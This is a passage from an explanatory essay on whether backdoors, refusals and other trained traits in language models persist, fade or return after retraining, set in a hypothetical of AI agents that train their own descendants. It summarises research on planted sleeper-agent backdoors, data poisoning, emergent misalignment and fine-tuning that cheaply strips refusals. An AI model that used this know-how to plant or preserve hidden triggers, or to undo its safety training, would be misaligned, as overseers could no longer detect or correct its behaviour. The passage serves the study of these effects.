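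This result fits Hiratani's formula, which predicts the worst losses when two tasks have similar features but require different outputs. Backdoors with triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase. Huang and colleagues suggest that the new training overwrote a single connection from that phrase to an action, and that both backdoors then used this connection. In a lineage, a rerouted trait would be easy to misread. The descendant still responds to its ancestor's trigger, so it has inherited something, but selection would now act on a different behaviour.

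In a further round of training, Huang and colleagues removed the newer backdoor by showing the model that backdoor's trigger followed by ordinary behaviour. In 35 of 40 such runs, the original backdoor also ended below 5%, although no training example contained its trigger. Many of those original backdoors had already weakened before this round.

Similar side effects appeared in models that had acquired two to four backdoors together. Training one away brought 52 of 60 other backdoors below 5%. If ordinary traits behave the same way, a set of ten habits would tend to survive or disappear together.

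### What remains inside the model

A backdoor can stop affecting behaviour and still remain in the model. In one version of their removal training, Huang and colleagues taught models to announce the newer trigger and then refuse the harmful action. The models almost completely stopped taking the action, but all three models they checked still recognised the trigger 100% of the time, which a test that counted only actions would have missed.

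They also looked inside a model whose original backdoor no longer showed in its behaviour, using a method that estimates which words each layer of the network makes more likely. Given the original trigger, the model answered normally, and words suited to that answer dominated its final layers. But words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers. This is one example, and it doesn't establish that the trait is latent, meaning that a little training would bring the behaviour back.

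Internal measurements can work much better when a backdoor is still active. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic built simple detectors from a model's internal activity when it answered yes or no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detectors scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, without information about the triggers or the harmful behaviour. If this worked on retrained descendants, a researcher could count how many had a hidden trait without knowing its trigger. Hubinger warns, however, that the results may not be representative of traits that arise naturally, because these models acquired their backdoors artificially.

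### Clean data that strengthens a planted effect

In other studies, harmless data has weakened backdoors or left them unchanged, but in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which it made a planted effect much stronger. They took examples that had little or no effect when a model trained on them alone, then mixed in clean examples of the same kind.

| Planted effect in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model | Planted examples alone | With clean examples mixed in |
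|---|---|---|
| Replying in German to a user with a certain name | 0% | 72% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona for that user | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned replies under a certain instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The German result is the strangest, because the training examples were lists of numbers with no German in them. A model told to speak German had written some of the lists, and the trained model picked up the German from the numbers. Longer training on those lists alone still produced no German, so the extra training steps can't explain the increase. Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide a contrast, without which the training data doesn't show whether the effect goes with the task or with the user's name.

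The clean data needed to resemble the planted data for the German replies to appear. The replies disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. In most runs that updated every weight of a smaller Google model, the German replies appeared but then vanished as training continued.

In all these experiments, the clean and planted examples were part of the same round of training, so the results provide no evidence that a later round of harmless work will strengthen an inherited backdoor. The results are more relevant to inheritance through data. If an agent trains the bookkeeper on the letter-writer's outputs together with similar outputs from other agents, the bookkeeper might pick up a trait of the letter-writer's that it would not have learned from those outputs alone. A researcher who tested each parent's data separately would then underestimate what the bookkeeper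 could inherit.

### From backdoors to ordinary traits

A trait that appears all the time should get far more corrective training than a backdoor, which appears only when triggered. If the letter-writing model put a line of verse in every reply, each page of accounts without verse would train it out of the habit. If it added verse only when a lighthouse was mentioned, accounts that never mention lighthouses would not teach it to respond differently when one comes up.

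Zhan and colleagues' experiments partly test this. Two of their variants showed the planted behaviour in 99% and 87% of tests without the trigger, and in both it fell to zero within the first pass through the SFT data. The variants that confined the behaviour to triggered inputs retained at least some of it through several passes. But the two indiscriminate variants also had negative gradient compatibility, so the experiment can't show whether the behaviour disappeared for that reason or because it occurred without the trigger. These explanations may be nearly equivalent, since a behaviour that intrudes on every example will tend to have a gradient opposed to those examples.

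Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can damage a model's safety training, which is supposed to apply to every conversation. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, likened the *Sleeper Agents* result to earlier findings that a little fine-tuning can remove safety training. Hubinger replied that those findings may point in the opposite direction, because they show that fine-tuned behaviour can be easy to remove, while the backdoors were hard to remove. Safety habits and backdoors both come from fine-tuning and aren't fundamentally different, but the fine-tuning that removes safety habits can use the kinds of input where those habits appear, whereas safety training never reached the inputs that trigger the backdoor.

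By that reasoning, the payout habit is somewhere between a backdoor and an always-present style. Its trigger is very broad, since it appears whenever a customer asks about a claim, and only then. Accounts contain no such questions, so retraining as a bookkeeper is fairly similar to the backdoor experiments. Retraining as a sales agent is very different, because every example contains the trigger and teaches the opposite response. In both jobs, the habit of writing short sentences is more vulnerable to retraining than the payout habit, because any long sentence in the training data weakens it.

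Other differences could make ordinary traits either more or less durable than backdoors. Researchers usually train a backdoor until it appears in every triggered test, which probably makes it stronger than a habit a model picked up incidentally. But much else that the model has learned about insurance and honesty may support caution about payouts, whereas the link between lighthouses and verse is arbitrary. All the backdoors here came from fine-tuning, and behaviour planted during pretraining may be more or less durable.

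A triggered trait's rarity protects it from retraining but also weakens selection on it. Suppose a habit doubles the number of copies an agent gets from each job in which the habit appears. If it appears in every job, carriers reproduce twice as fast as other agents, and the habit can spread as long as more than half their descendants inherit it. If its trigger comes up in one job in 100, carriers have an average advantage of only 1%, and the habit can spread only if more than 99% of their descendants inherit it. No retrained model in Zhan and colleagues' main experiment kept more than 20% of its backdoor.

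Planting a backdoor can also make an agent worse at its job. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 101 of 300 programming problems before it acquired the backdoor and 20 afterward. If that loss reduced demand for copies of the agent, even a durable backdoor would spread only if it brought in enough extra work to make up for the work that agents with it could no longer do.

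## Suppressed behaviour that comes back

After training on accounts, the bookkeeper may promise payouts as freely as a model that never learned to avoid such promises. If retraining erased the habit of avoiding them, the bookkeeper will need as many examples to relearn it as that other model would need to learn it. If the habit is latent, something in the weights still favours it, much as some models keep traces of backdoors that no longer affect their behaviour. Testing replies can't distinguish the two cases, but a latent habit could return in later generations, perhaps through training meant for something else.

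### Testing for a latent trait

The most direct test is relearning speed, measured by how many examples the bookkeeper needs when a researcher trains it to decline again. The count is hard to interpret without a control, because a capable model can learn a simple habit quickly even when the habit is new to it. The best control would be a copy of the original agent that trained on the same accounts but was never a letter-writer. Both models should also decline equally often before the test, since a model that already declines 20% of the time has a head start.

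A researcher can also use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the network's internal activity. A probe might show that the bookkeeper still distinguishes questions about claims from other questions in the way the letter-writer did. This is weaker evidence, because a network can contain information it never uses, and the control may contain it too.

Another test is to train the model on data that doesn't contain the trait. If the trait comes back anyway, the model can't have learned it from that data. If it doesn't come back, training on other data might still revive it.

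Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, measured relearning speed and used probes on small models that write children's stories. The models first learned to write stories with plot twists, and then fine-tuning trained the twists out. Finally, the researchers trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control that had never seen any. In two of the fine-tuned models, twists had become as rare as in the control, which makes for a fair comparison:

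| Model | Stories with a twist before relearning | After 30 training steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out at a higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out at a lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps, the models that had once written twists were at or above the level the control reached after 300. By 3,000 steps the advantage was gone, so a researcher who tested only at the end would have missed it.

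These percentages are rough, because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% may mean nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. The probe results support the same conclusion, since the probes could still detect twists in the models' internal activity. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, almost all of this information remained.

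### Wrappers

Jain and colleagues explain these results by saying that fine-tuning often leaves an ability intact and adds a thin "wrapper" that changes how the model uses it. They show this most clearly in small networks trained to count letters. One network practised counting almost entirely on the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b instead, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a. The network could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

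The network apparently did something close to that. When the researchers deleted the 5 to 15 neurons that most interfered with the old task, it counted a's correctly again and got worse at counting b's. Probes could usually still read the number of a's from the network's intermediate layers.

Further training on counting a also revived that ability. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b, networks with plenty of earlier practice at counting b recovered it in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with very little took about 3,000. The control, which had learned to count b but not a, took about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Networks therefore relearned the task faster than the control learned it, although the difference was sometimes smaller than one might expect if fine-tuning had only added a thin wrapper over the old ability.

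The experiment made a wrapper unusually easy to learn, because adding one was a perfect shortcut. The learning rate also mattered. Fine-tuning ran at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, and in some networks the higher of these two rates damaged the information that the probes were meant to detect.

The abilities that survived were also ones the networks had learned in pretraining. A fine-tuned trait such as the payout habit might be the wrapper, and the readiness to promise payouts might remain intact underneath. If so, these results are good evidence that a lineage will keep its pretrained abilities, but they suggest its fine-tuned habits are easy to remove.

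### Refusals lost to harmless training

Refusing dangerous requests is the best-studied habit of this kind. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies. Both models became more willing to help with harmful requests, even though the data wasn't meant to teach that.

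Harmful data weakened refusals much more. Just 10 examples, costing less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, but trained the model to put obedience first, had a similar effect. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data may weaken refusals because the model forgets its safety training, or because practice at being helpful conflicts with refusing.

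Newer open models show the same weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two of them on 3,000 randomly chosen Dolly examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even training on school mathematics problems made Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Google model substantially less safe, though again the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

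By the measure used for the bookkeeper, these refusals lasted fairly well. If every unsuccessful request counts as a refusal, Qwen refused 97.9% of requests before training and 87.3% afterwards, a retention of 89%. The same change is a sixfold rise in successful attacks, from 2.1% to 12.7%. Llama's retention was 93%.

Bach and colleagues also tested whether the models were returning to older behaviour or drifting. They trained models on either the fifth of examples with the largest gradients or a fifth from the middle of the range. In Qwen, the large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained version than the mid-range examples did (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from its safety-trained version (0.25 against 0.17). Three times as many harmful requests also succeeded. Many of the large-gradient examples called for a very short answer where the safety-trained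 model would have written a long one, so a harmless mismatch in format may be enough to push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

### Relearning after unlearning

Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular content from a model, such as private or copyrighted text. Because it targets the content directly, it should weaken a trait more than ordinary retraining does, such as training on bookkeeping tasks. If the content still comes back after unlearning, ordinary retraining probably leaves a good deal of a trait in place.

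*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a Llama 2 model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to remove what it had learned about ten of the authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained questions about the same ten authors, but none that asked for their full names. The other contained questions that asked for the full names of different authors. The researchers then asked the model for the original ten authors' full names and accepted only exact matches.

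Questions about other authors restored the names more reliably. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, a few updates on these questions brought back missing names, while questions about the forgotten authors brought back none, even though they mention those authors by name. Questions about other authors can teach a model how to phrase an answer but not an invented person's full name, so the names must still have been in the weights. Yoon and colleagues found that questions with the same form as the forgotten ones produced similar internal activity and similar gradients, so training on one kind also helped the model answer the other.

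They also report that meaningless filler text revived answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about him did. That result is less convincing because they measured overlap with the original model's wording and used the best score from each training run.

Models also relearn the removed material itself quickly. When *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained several models on the suppressed facts, those treated with three common unlearning methods recovered them rapidly, while a model trained from the beginning without the facts resisted relearning best. But unlearning can also cause some lasting loss. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retaught models improved but never quite matched the original, and the gap was wider when unlearning had removed more.

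These experiments mostly concern facts, and habits may behave differently. If they don't, whether a suppressed habit returns may depend less on the subject of a descendant's next job than on the form of its training examples. For example, the payout habit might return when a descendant learns to answer letters about changes of address, if those letters follow the same pattern as questions about claims.

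### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that late training is easy to undo because language models are elastic, meaning that they show both resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original pattern of outputs. Rebound is its tendency to return to that pattern when later training works against the fine-tuning, and to return faster the further the fine-tuning had moved it.

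The argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because standard coding methods use about −log₂ p bits to store a token that the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Lowering the training loss is therefore the same as making the compressed file smaller.

Now imagine one model of limited size that has to compress an enormous pretraining dataset, a much smaller fine-tuning dataset and a tiny amount of new text. As the amount of new text grows, the model fits both older datasets less well. Under certain assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that its fit to the fine-tuning data worsens faster, by a factor of roughly

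k = size of pretraining data / size of fine-tuning data

If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning dataset, further training weakens the fine-tuned behaviour about 10,000 times as much as the pretrained behaviour. "Language Models Resist Alignment" compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff spring (the large dataset) stretches much less than the weak one (the small dataset).

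The proof doesn't directly cover retrained agents. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas the bookkeeper trains only on accounts and gets no reward for preserving its fit to the larger dataset. The compression argument may describe where models tend to end up, but it doesn't explain how a series of separate training runs would get them there.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones, and later versions to imitate earlier ones. The second direction produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions used different target texts, so part of the difference could come from the earlier versions' answers being easier to predict.

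Researchers tested for rebound by training Llama 2 7B and a smaller Google model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more examples from the first set initially scored higher, but their scores then fell faster and ended up lower. The scores dropped steeply at first and later levelled off.

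Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that rebound was also stronger in the larger ones. It was stronger too in models with more pretraining. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models generally forget less, but much of what they measured was knowledge from pretraining, while Ji and colleagues measured behaviour added afterwards. A larger model could easily be better at keeping pretrained knowledge and worse at keeping behaviour added later.

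### Rebound without a memory of pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound through the training steps themselves. In the simplest case, where each reply is a single token and training on one reply doesn't directly affect the others, their formula for the change in a trait after one step of SFT is

ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [D − S N₊ + (1 − S) N₋]

S is the probability that a reply shows the trait, and η is the learning rate. D is the driving force, which is positive when the training examples resemble the model's replies with the trait more than its replies without it. N₊ is the chance that two randomly chosen replies with the trait are identical, which measures how narrow the trait is. N₋ is the same measure for replies without the trait. The last two terms in the brackets make up the rebound force.

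The rebound force arises because each step of SFT raises the scores of replies in the training data and lowers the scores of the model's current replies, and it lowers the most probable replies most. A trait that depends on one very probable sentence is therefore more exposed to this force than a trait spread over many sentences.

Suppose the letter-writing model declines 90% of the time, the new training favours neither declining nor promising (D = 0), and the model's promises take five equally common forms (N₋ = 0.2). If the model always declines in the same words, N₊ is 1 and the expression in brackets is −0.88. If it declines in ten equally common ways, N₊ is 0.1 and the expression is −0.07. The habit of declining therefore initially fades more than 12 times as fast with fixed wording as with varied wording.

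The factor S(1 − S) has the opposite effect on very strong traits. If the wording is fixed and the chance of declining is 99%, the first step removes only about an eighth as much as it does at 90%. This fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that stronger backdoors last longer.

This simple formula has no term for pretraining. If D stayed at zero and the variety of replies didn't change, the habit would settle at 17% with the fixed wording and 67% with the ten forms, whatever the original agent did. A trait can therefore fade as if the model were being pulled back to its original state, even when no such pull exists. In the full formula, training on one reply can affect others, which could bring in the influence of earlier learning.

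Huang, Chen and Dong tested the theory's predictions on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained Llama and Gemma on safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. Likewise, models trained on bad advice lost most of their bad behaviour after a few steps of training on good advice. This suggests that rebound depends on the order of training rather than on whether the behaviour is desirable.

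They also varied the wording of the refusals. One dataset used the same sentence every time, another used ten sentences, a third used natural refusals, and a fourth used those natural refusals rewritten in ten styles. Models that started out equally safe lost their safety faster when they had been trained on less varied refusals. This was true even when the later training used ordinary Alpaca data, which is closer to the bookkeeper's situation than training on unsafe answers.

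### Faster relearning after earlier exposure

The same theory predicts that a trait can leave a trace after its expression has returned to normal. Training can change which refusals a model would choose if it refused, without changing how often it refuses. If the model were later trained on the same data again, it would already favour those refusals, so the driving force would be stronger.

To check this, Huang, Chen and Dong trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it, and then trained them towards it again. They started the last stage only once the behaviour had returned to its original level, to within half a percentage point for safety and for positive reviews. Models that had spent longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster.

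They also measured how well Gemma 2B, after its safety had returned to the starting level, still predicted the safe answers from the first stage. Averaged over three runs and converted from log-probabilities, the typical probability it gave each token was:

| Training in the first stage | Safe answers | Positive film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.2% | 5.0% |
| 128 steps | 31.7% | 5.6% |
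| 1,024 steps | 35.2% | 5.7% |

The models behaved like the original in tests but still predicted the old training data better than the original did. Ji and colleagues' elasticity can't fully explain this, because a simple pull towards pretraining would remove this trace of the old training along with the behaviour.

Some of the difference may come from the other models' extra practice with that kind of prompt and answer, since the original model had been through neither stage. Even the stage that trained the behaviour away gave them such practice. A model trained only on the opposite examples would be a better control. The continued rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is harder to explain this way, but for film reviews it is very small.

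The learning rates were also low. The safety experiments used a rate of 0.0000005, a fortieth of the rate Bach and colleagues used for ordinary fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that higher rates could damage hidden abilities, so an agent that trains its copies at such rates might leave weaker traces of the suppressed behaviour.

### Misaligning and realigning the same model

Researchers have also studied reversing emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as risky financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) created 12 kinds of bad training data by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They misaligned models with each kind, then retrained them on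 good examples for each combination of subject and task.

Good examples of most kinds brought bad behaviour close to zero, whatever had caused it. Bad behaviour spread less evenly and was usually strongest on the task the model had trained on, even when the subject changed. A descendant may therefore recover its earlier good behaviour through a task that has little to do with the one that spoiled it.

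Askin and colleagues found a similar imbalance when models learned from other models. Misaligned students returned to nearly their original level when they learned from an aligned teacher. In the opposite direction, the misaligned teachers behaved badly in 83% of tests, but SFT on their replies raised Llama 8B students from 7% to only 58%. The researchers had filtered bad replies out of that data, which could explain much of the shortfall. But filtering made little difference when the students wrote their own replies and the teacher scored each token, and students trained that way still reached only 67%.

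They suggest that good behaviour was easier to restore because the models had gone through extensive safety training before the experiment. So the default that returns needn't come from pretraining. Both here and in Bach and colleagues' experiments, models moved away from the behaviour added most recently. Bach and colleagues' model moved from its safety training towards its pretrained behaviour, while the models here moved from bad behaviour added later back towards their safety training.

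In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Their initial results suggested that about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model and that the second round of risky advice barely affected it.

But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparently instant realignment disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. It isn't clear why length mattered so much, but Bach and colleagues' results also suggest that a mismatch in answer length can change a model substantially.

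This casts doubt on claims about speed when the two sets of training data differ in style as well as in the behaviour of interest. It doesn't contradict the finding that good data from many sources can eventually realign a model. Huang, Chen and Dong's report that bad behaviour disappears within a few steps could have the same problem with style. Their comparison of relearning speeds is safer, because models with long and short first stages relearned from the same kind of data.

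### When a latent trait counts as inherited

In a lineage, retraining tends to replace a late addition such as the payout habit with whatever the model did before, which lowers the habit's transmission rate. But the habit may take little training to recover, so a test just after retraining can make the loss look more permanent than it is.

If a descendant relearns a trait faster than a suitable control, that is good evidence that it carries something from its ancestor. Whether that matters for selection depends on the training the lineage will receive. Suppose the bookkeeper needs 30 reminders to start declining again, while a control with no letter-writer among its ancestors needs 500. If the next job supplies 100 reminders, the habit will appear in the bookkeeper's line but not in the control's, and the difference is due to inheritance. If the job supplies 5, neither line will show the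 habit. If it supplies 1,000, both will, and ancestry will only make the habit appear sooner in the bookkeeper's line.

A latent trait should therefore count as inherited, for the purposes of selection, when the lineage's normal training brings it back in descendants of carriers but not in comparable models without such ancestors. Researchers could measure this by testing descendants right after retraining and again after a fixed amount of later training, and putting controls through the same steps. If 20 of 100 descendants declined in the first test and 70 in the second, compared with 0 and 10 of 100 controls, ancestry would account for a difference of 20 percentage points at first and 60 later. Researchers who include latent traits in a transmission rate would need to report the amount and kind of later training, just as they need to report the threshold for an ordinary rate.

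## How the way a trait was learned affects how long it lasts

Suppose two letter-writing agents both decline to promise payouts in 95% of tests. One learned the habit entirely from a short round of fine-tuning. The other had the same fine-tuning, but its developer also mixed similar letters into its pretraining data. The agents' replies look the same in tests, but after both train on the same accounts, the second may keep more of the habit.

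### Equal scores, different retention

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the way a trait was learned affects how long it lasts. The researchers pretrained small language models on web text, trained them on a target dataset of music or instructions, and then fine-tuned them on a different subject, such as chemistry. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A second group had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 20 billion tokens. For some models, the researchers also included part or all of the target data in pretraining, which they call early exposure.

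One experiment with the smaller models used 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music as the target data. Pretraining included none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of this music, which made up at most about 3% of the pretraining data. Every model then trained on the music until it stopped improving, and finally on chemistry.

Before training on chemistry, all the models predicted unfamiliar music about equally well. Afterwards, the ones with more early exposure predicted it better, regardless of the size of their music dataset. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), a thesis on the same experiments, plots the models' prediction losses on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the benefit can't be much more than 0.8 and is probably a good deal less. A reduction of 0.1 would mean that the model gave a typical token of music about 10% more probability. These results only measure prediction, and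 a habit such as declining to promise payouts might respond differently.

The models with more early exposure had also seen more music in total. To separate timing from amount, Feng and colleagues gave each model one pass through the music data and varied how much of that pass came during pretraining. With the total fixed, moving more of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music before the chemistry training and better at it afterwards.

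They conclude that it is best to put some, but not all, of the music into pretraining. But they also report that retention kept improving as they moved more music there, which suggests that putting all or nearly all of it into pretraining would be best for retention alone. A split makes more sense for a developer who also wants the model to be good at music straight away.

Results for the larger models were mostly similar. Early exposure helped them retain music, but at a given level of performance on the new task, it made no noticeable difference to how well they retained FLAN, an older instruction dataset. It did help them retain Tulu 3, a newer and broader one. The FLAN result is a reason for caution, because following instructions is closer to a behavioural habit than predicting music is.

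Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They couldn't change its pretraining, so they measured how familiar each instruction example was by the original pretrained model's loss on it. They then trained the instruction-tuned version on chemistry. Its predictions worsened about a quarter as much on familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones it had predicted equally well before the chemistry training. This is only a correlation, and familiar examples may be easier to retain for other reasons, such as using more common words.

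### Why early exposure might help

The explanation that Feng and colleagues propose starts from a simplified network in which a feature's strength is the product of two weights, a and b. If the data calls for a strength of t, the loss is (ab − t)², and its slope with respect to a is

2(ab − t)b

If both weights are zero, the slope for each is zero, so training can't start the feature. If a and b are both 0.1 and t is 1, the slope for each is −0.198, so training can strengthen the feature.

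Now suppose that some features can help a model predict music well, but web text and chemistry never activate them. A model that has read only web text has these features at zero. It can learn music only by changing features that chemistry also uses, and the chemistry training then changes those features again. Early exposure to music moves the music-only features away from zero. Training on music can then strengthen them, and training on chemistry doesn't change them.

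The formal proof of this account relies on two assumptions that can't both be true. The first is that in the mixed pretraining data, the music-only features are stronger than the features on which music and web text conflict. The second is that music requires the conflicting features to be more than twice as strong as the music-only ones. Both kinds of feature get their strength from the same share of music in the mixture, and web text can only strengthen the conflicting ones, so the conflicting features would have to be stronger in the mixture too.

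The basic mechanism may still be right, but the experiments didn't look for such features inside the language models, and weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero. Feng describes the theory as an illustration rather than a proof about modern language models.

### Dispositions that begin in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the payout habit. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only what the data contained about AI. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

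All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. Before and after this training, the researchers described scenarios to the models and had them choose between a good action and a bad one. Before, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on additional good examples chose it 9% of the time. Afterwards, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 34% and 9%. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, although part of that change could come from the prompt.

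The extra bad examples had no such lasting effect. They raised bad choices from 45% to 51% at first, but after the same later training, the model given these examples chose the bad action less often than the model given ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples in pretraining made bad behaviour easier for later training to target. Learning a trait in pretraining evidently doesn't protect it from training that opposes it.

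Studies of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, suggest the same. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted four kinds of behaviour using 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three persisted after post-training, including false beliefs and a tendency to reveal private text from the prompt. The fourth, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present, did not persist, and it is the behaviour that safety training most directly opposes.

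In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), backdoors seemed to persist through continued pretraining, but SFT on safe behaviour greatly weakened them. Backdoors learned in fine-tuning can be just as vulnerable. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated one such backdoor in models of three sizes. These experiments used different models and triggers, so they don't show whether a backdoor lasts longer when a model learns it in pretraining.

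Removing data has less consistent effects than adding it. When Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a model's training data, the model chose the bad action 31% of the time before post-training, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. But Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that a model pretrained only on safe text was the least safe of their four models before any fine-tuning. The other three had also seen rewritten versions of harmful text and examples of refusals. A model that has never seen harmful requests may not have learned to refuse them.

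Sam and colleagues introduced this safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. They later fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety. According to their abstract, starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining works best, but in their chart of results after the mathematics, the models that started immediately or after 20% did best. Only the 20% start does well in both. Models that started later also saw less safety data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of training before SFT, which suggests that a disposition needn't be present from the beginning.

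### Personality directions that last

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal signs of four personality traits (evil, flattery, rudeness and humour) in OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's developers had published copies of it from many points in its pretraining.

For each trait, researchers prompted the model to write some responses that showed the trait and some that showed its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set, then subtracted the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The result is a persona vector, a direction in that activity associated with the trait. Adding the vector while the model writes should make it show more of the trait.

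Vectors from only 0.22% of the way through pretraining still had this effect on the finished, post-trained model. But their directions changed during pretraining: the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In Apertus, another open model, however, vectors for evil taken from most points in pretraining had almost no effect on the finished version.

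The finished models weren't evil by default; the researchers had to add the vector to bring the trait out. Preference training reduced the effect of the vectors for evil and flattery but didn't eliminate it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't follow directions that first appeared during fine-tuning, so they can't say whether those would have disappeared sooner. But their results suggest that many fine-tuned agents descended from one base model will share much the same directions, even if their behaviour differs.

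### Facts inserted by editing

Model editing makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used it to replace 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew well with false ones. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material and compared how well the models retained the false facts and 100 facts from pretraining.

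About 80% of the pretrained facts remained after each of four kinds of fine-tuning. The edited facts usually survived at lower rates. For example, one edit made the model complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple" instead of "Microsoft". Straight after the edit, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. This fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through a set of web text, and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. The model's most likely answer became "Intel", whereas a simple pull towards pretraining would have restored "Microsoft".

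A strong trait may still be fragile. Models gave the edited answers an average probability above 99% and the pretrained answers only about 60%, yet the pretrained answers lasted longer. Zhan and colleagues found that stronger backdoors survived better, but all the variants they compared had learned the backdoor through fine-tuning. Strength may predict durability well only among traits learned in the same way.

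Wen and Zhang suggest two reasons for the difference. Pretraining expresses a fact in many ways, whereas editing often uses a single sentence pattern. Editing also tends to concentrate the change in a few layers. When they fine-tuned only the last 8 of the model's 48 layers, which left the edited layer untouched, the edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones.

The editing method mattered too. Facts edited in with MALMEN lasted about as well as pretrained ones through three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. Facts edited in with ROME lasted poorly through those three, but best of all when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements like the ones used for editing. Because the edited facts were false and had to displace true ones, the experiment can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of contradicting what the model had already learned.

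### Safety training before or after other work

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of two rounds of fine-tuning matters. They paired three safety tasks with three tests of science or common sense, then trained Llama 2 7B on each pair in both orders, using the same number of examples for every task.

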